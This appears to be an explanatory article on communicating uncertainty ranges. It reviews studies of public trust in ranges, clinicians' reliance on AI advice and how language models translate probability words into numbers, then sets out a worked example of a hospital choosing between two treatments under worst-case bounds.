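Many scientists and officials fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read short news-style texts on topics such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

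The table combines the first four experiments and shows, in standard deviations, how each addition changed readers' average answers compared with the figure alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Added to the figure | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

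Readers noticed the range but trusted the figure only slightly less, and their trust in the source hardly changed. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an estimate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain and had no detectable effect on trust.

In the third experiment, a range with a central figure did not significantly reduce trust, but a range without one reduced it by about a third of a standard deviation. Worst-case bounds have no central figure, and adding the midpoint to gain trust would suggest that the hospital knows more than it does. The hospital could instead print the observed survival rates of 60% and 80% beside the bounds, with a note that these rates describe only the patients who took each treatment.

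In the second experiment, making the range half or twice as wide had no significant effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers may need an explanation of what the width means for their decision. For example, the hospital can write that the range of −48 to +52 points does not show which treatment is better, whereas every value from +5 to +35 favours B.

The ranges in these experiments were mostly narrow, came from sampling error and did not affect any choice the readers had to make. The results are therefore reassuring about official statistics but provide little evidence of how a patient would react to learning that survival on B is between 24% and 94%. In earlier research on environmental risks that van der Bles and colleagues cite, some people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and others took it as a sign of the opposite.

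### Understanding and decisions

People can trust a range and still misunderstand it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave nurses and shift planners a prototype that forecast patients' care needs and staff absences over the next 30 days, with 95% prediction intervals. Participants often misinterpreted the intervals, and seeing the intervals made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence is not necessarily harmful, because planners should be less sure of an unreliable forecast.

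The quality and format of uncertainty information may both matter. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses rated several kinds of graph. They gave mixed ratings to graphs of predictions alone and negative ratings to graphs with uncalibrated intervals, which they found unclear and of little clinical use. In a skin cancer screening study that Rollwagen and colleagues cite, people were better at judging when to rely on an AI system if it expressed its uncertainty as a frequency, such as 7 cases out of 10.

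An uncertainty score does not reliably stop people from accepting wrong answers. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells with the model's uncertainty score beside each one. They agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses to wrong classifications. Some of these misclassifications had low uncertainty scores, so the scores were falsely reassuring. The study had no comparison group without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores reduced mistakes.

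The largest recent experiment compared types of AI advice, none of which included intervals. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical-care physicians to treat up to six difficult invented cases of sepsis. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician received one randomly assigned type of AI advice and also treated one case without any.

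| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation gave the best results even though it was usually wrong. When it was poor, physicians often moved to a similar but better treatment, such as a slightly different dose. Some said the advice made them think harder about the case. Only the difference between giving one recommendation and listing options to avoid was statistically significant, but a hospital choosing a format now would still have reason to choose the single recommendation.

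The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians made substantially worse decisions when the AI was wrong and often could not tell which recommendations to trust.

### Common objections to ranges

The sepsis experiment partly supports the objection that users want one answer. Several physicians who saw multiple options found them confusing, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. But they were asking for an action, which an adviser can recommend while also giving the range behind it. Whether doctors choose better with both the recommendation and the range is an open question. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* lists trials of uncertainty displays among the research its field still needs.

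Another objection is that readers will take the middle of a range as the answer. For the hospital, they would conclude that B is better by 2 points, the midpoint of −48 and +52, although nothing in the records makes 2 more likely than −30 or +40. But readers may not always choose the middle. In a study that van der Bles and colleagues cite, people's opinions on climate change and gun laws influenced which values within a range they thought likely. So a doctor who already prefers B might read the same range as support for B.

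An adviser can make both mistakes less likely by explaining what would have to be true at each end of the interval. For B to be 48 points worse, for example, everyone who survived on A would have to have died on B. Doctors can then judge how plausible each end is instead of guessing where the truth lies between two numbers.

A third objection is that officials will use a wide range as an excuse to do nothing. Rollwagen and colleagues found lower confidence, which could lead to delay, but a fall in confidence doesn't show that anyone put off a necessary decision. The best protection against this is to list doing nothing as an option and calculate its results the same way as for any other option.

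For the hospital, doing nothing means letting doctors keep choosing between A and B. Of the 1,000 past patients, 660 survived under this arrangement. If doctors keep choosing the same way for similar patients, about 66% will survive. This estimate doesn't require knowing how patients would have fared on the treatment they didn't get. The rate could be as high as 94% if everyone took B, so the largest regret from leaving the choice to doctors is 28 points, compared with 52 for giving everyone A and 48 for giving everyone B. Doing nothing is therefore a reasonable choice if the hospital makes no assumptions about the missing outcomes. The hospital needs to choose between A and B only if it must give everyone the same treatment.

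The comparison changes if the hospital accepts a limit on how far the missing survival rates differ from the observed ones. Giving everyone B is better than current practice if more than 60% of the patients who took A would have survived on B. If the limit is 15 points, at least 65% of them would have, because the observed survival rate on B was 80%. Giving everyone B would then save at least 3.5 more patients in every 100 than current practice. A committee that accepts this limit cannot use the width of the range to justify keeping current practice.

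### Numbers and words

Advisers often use words such as "likely" instead of numbers. People differ in the probabilities they attach to these words, and language models may differ from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of eleven expressions represents and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

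The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, but usually assigned them higher probabilities. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People also disagree about this word, with answers clustering near 0% and 50%. A patient told that a side effect is "possible" or "unlikely" may therefore think the risk is lower than the model's estimate.

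The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and separately asked what number that word represents. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is the average error a model would make by always answering 50%. Even an error of 4.5 points could hide a useful difference in survival between two treatments.

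Words are even less suitable for bounds. "B is probably better" implies a probability that B is better, which a range of −48 to +52 points does not give. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a vague warning that a figure could be higher or lower also reduced trust more than giving the range did, while adding only the word "estimated" did not make readers think the figure was any less certain. An adviser should therefore give the numbers and use words to explain what they mean for the choice.

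### Rules in the European Union and the United States

EU law requires makers of medical software to describe its accuracy, but it does not specifically require a range for each patient. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires makers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of the devices' accuracy. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, but these duties do not apply yet. Article 13 requires instructions that state a system's accuracy and help users interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that helps the people overseeing the system stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

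In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The exemption does not mention intervals, but a report that states its data, assumptions and breakdown point would make this review easier.

Voluntary standards leave a similar gap. Gray and colleagues found that the main guidelines for reporting research on medical AI do not consistently cover the uncertainty of a model's output or how a tool should present that uncertainty.

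A required statement of accuracy also can't cover counterfactual outcomes, which nobody can observe.

### A model report for the hospital

The following report gives the recommendation first, because doctors want to know what to do, and then the figures they need to challenge it.

We recommend giving B to all future patients if the hospital accepts the 15-point limit described below. Otherwise, we recommend leaving the choice to doctors and collecting the evidence described at the end.

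| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Records | 700 patients took A and 420 survived (60%); 300 took B and 240 survived (80%) |
| Missing outcomes | How the 700 patients on A would have fared on B, and how the 300 on B would have fared on A |
| Bounds with no assumption | Survival of 42% to 72% on A and 24% to 94% on B; effect of B over A from −48 to +52 points |
| Assumption | For each treatment, missing and observed survival rates differ by at most 15 points, because mild and severe cases differed by 15 points in an earlier study |
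| Bounds with the assumption | Survival of 55.5% to 64.5% on A and 69.5% to 90.5% on B; effect of B over A from +5 to +35 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the effect, with the assumption | +0.1 to +39.9 points |
| Breakdown point | B may no longer be better if the limit is 20 points or more, or about 15 points after allowing for sampling error |

The last two rows show that the recommendation has little margin for error. A doctor who thinks the two groups of patients differed by slightly more than 15 points has good reason to question it.

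If the hospital accepts the limit, B has the highest survival rate in every remaining state of nature, so it is the best choice under every criterion. If the hospital makes no assumption, the options compare as follows.

| Criterion | Everyone gets A | Everyone gets B | Doctors choose as now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average survival, with equal weights | 57% | 59% | 66% | Doctors choose |
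| Lowest survival (maximin) | 42% | 24% | 66% | Doctors choose |
| Largest regret | 52 points | 48 points | 28 points | Doctors choose |

If the hospital must give everyone the same treatment, maximin selects A and the other two criteria select B. These results assume that survival is the only measure of welfare, that future patients will resemble past ones, and that doctors who still choose treatments will choose as they did before.

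To narrow the range, researchers could randomly offer B to some of the patients who would normally get A and record who survives. The unknown outcomes of such patients on B account for 70 of the 100 points between the worst-case bounds. Apart from sampling error, if more than 60% of them survive on B, giving everyone B is better than current practice. If more than about 69% survive, B is also better than A, regardless of how the patients who normally get B would have fared on A.
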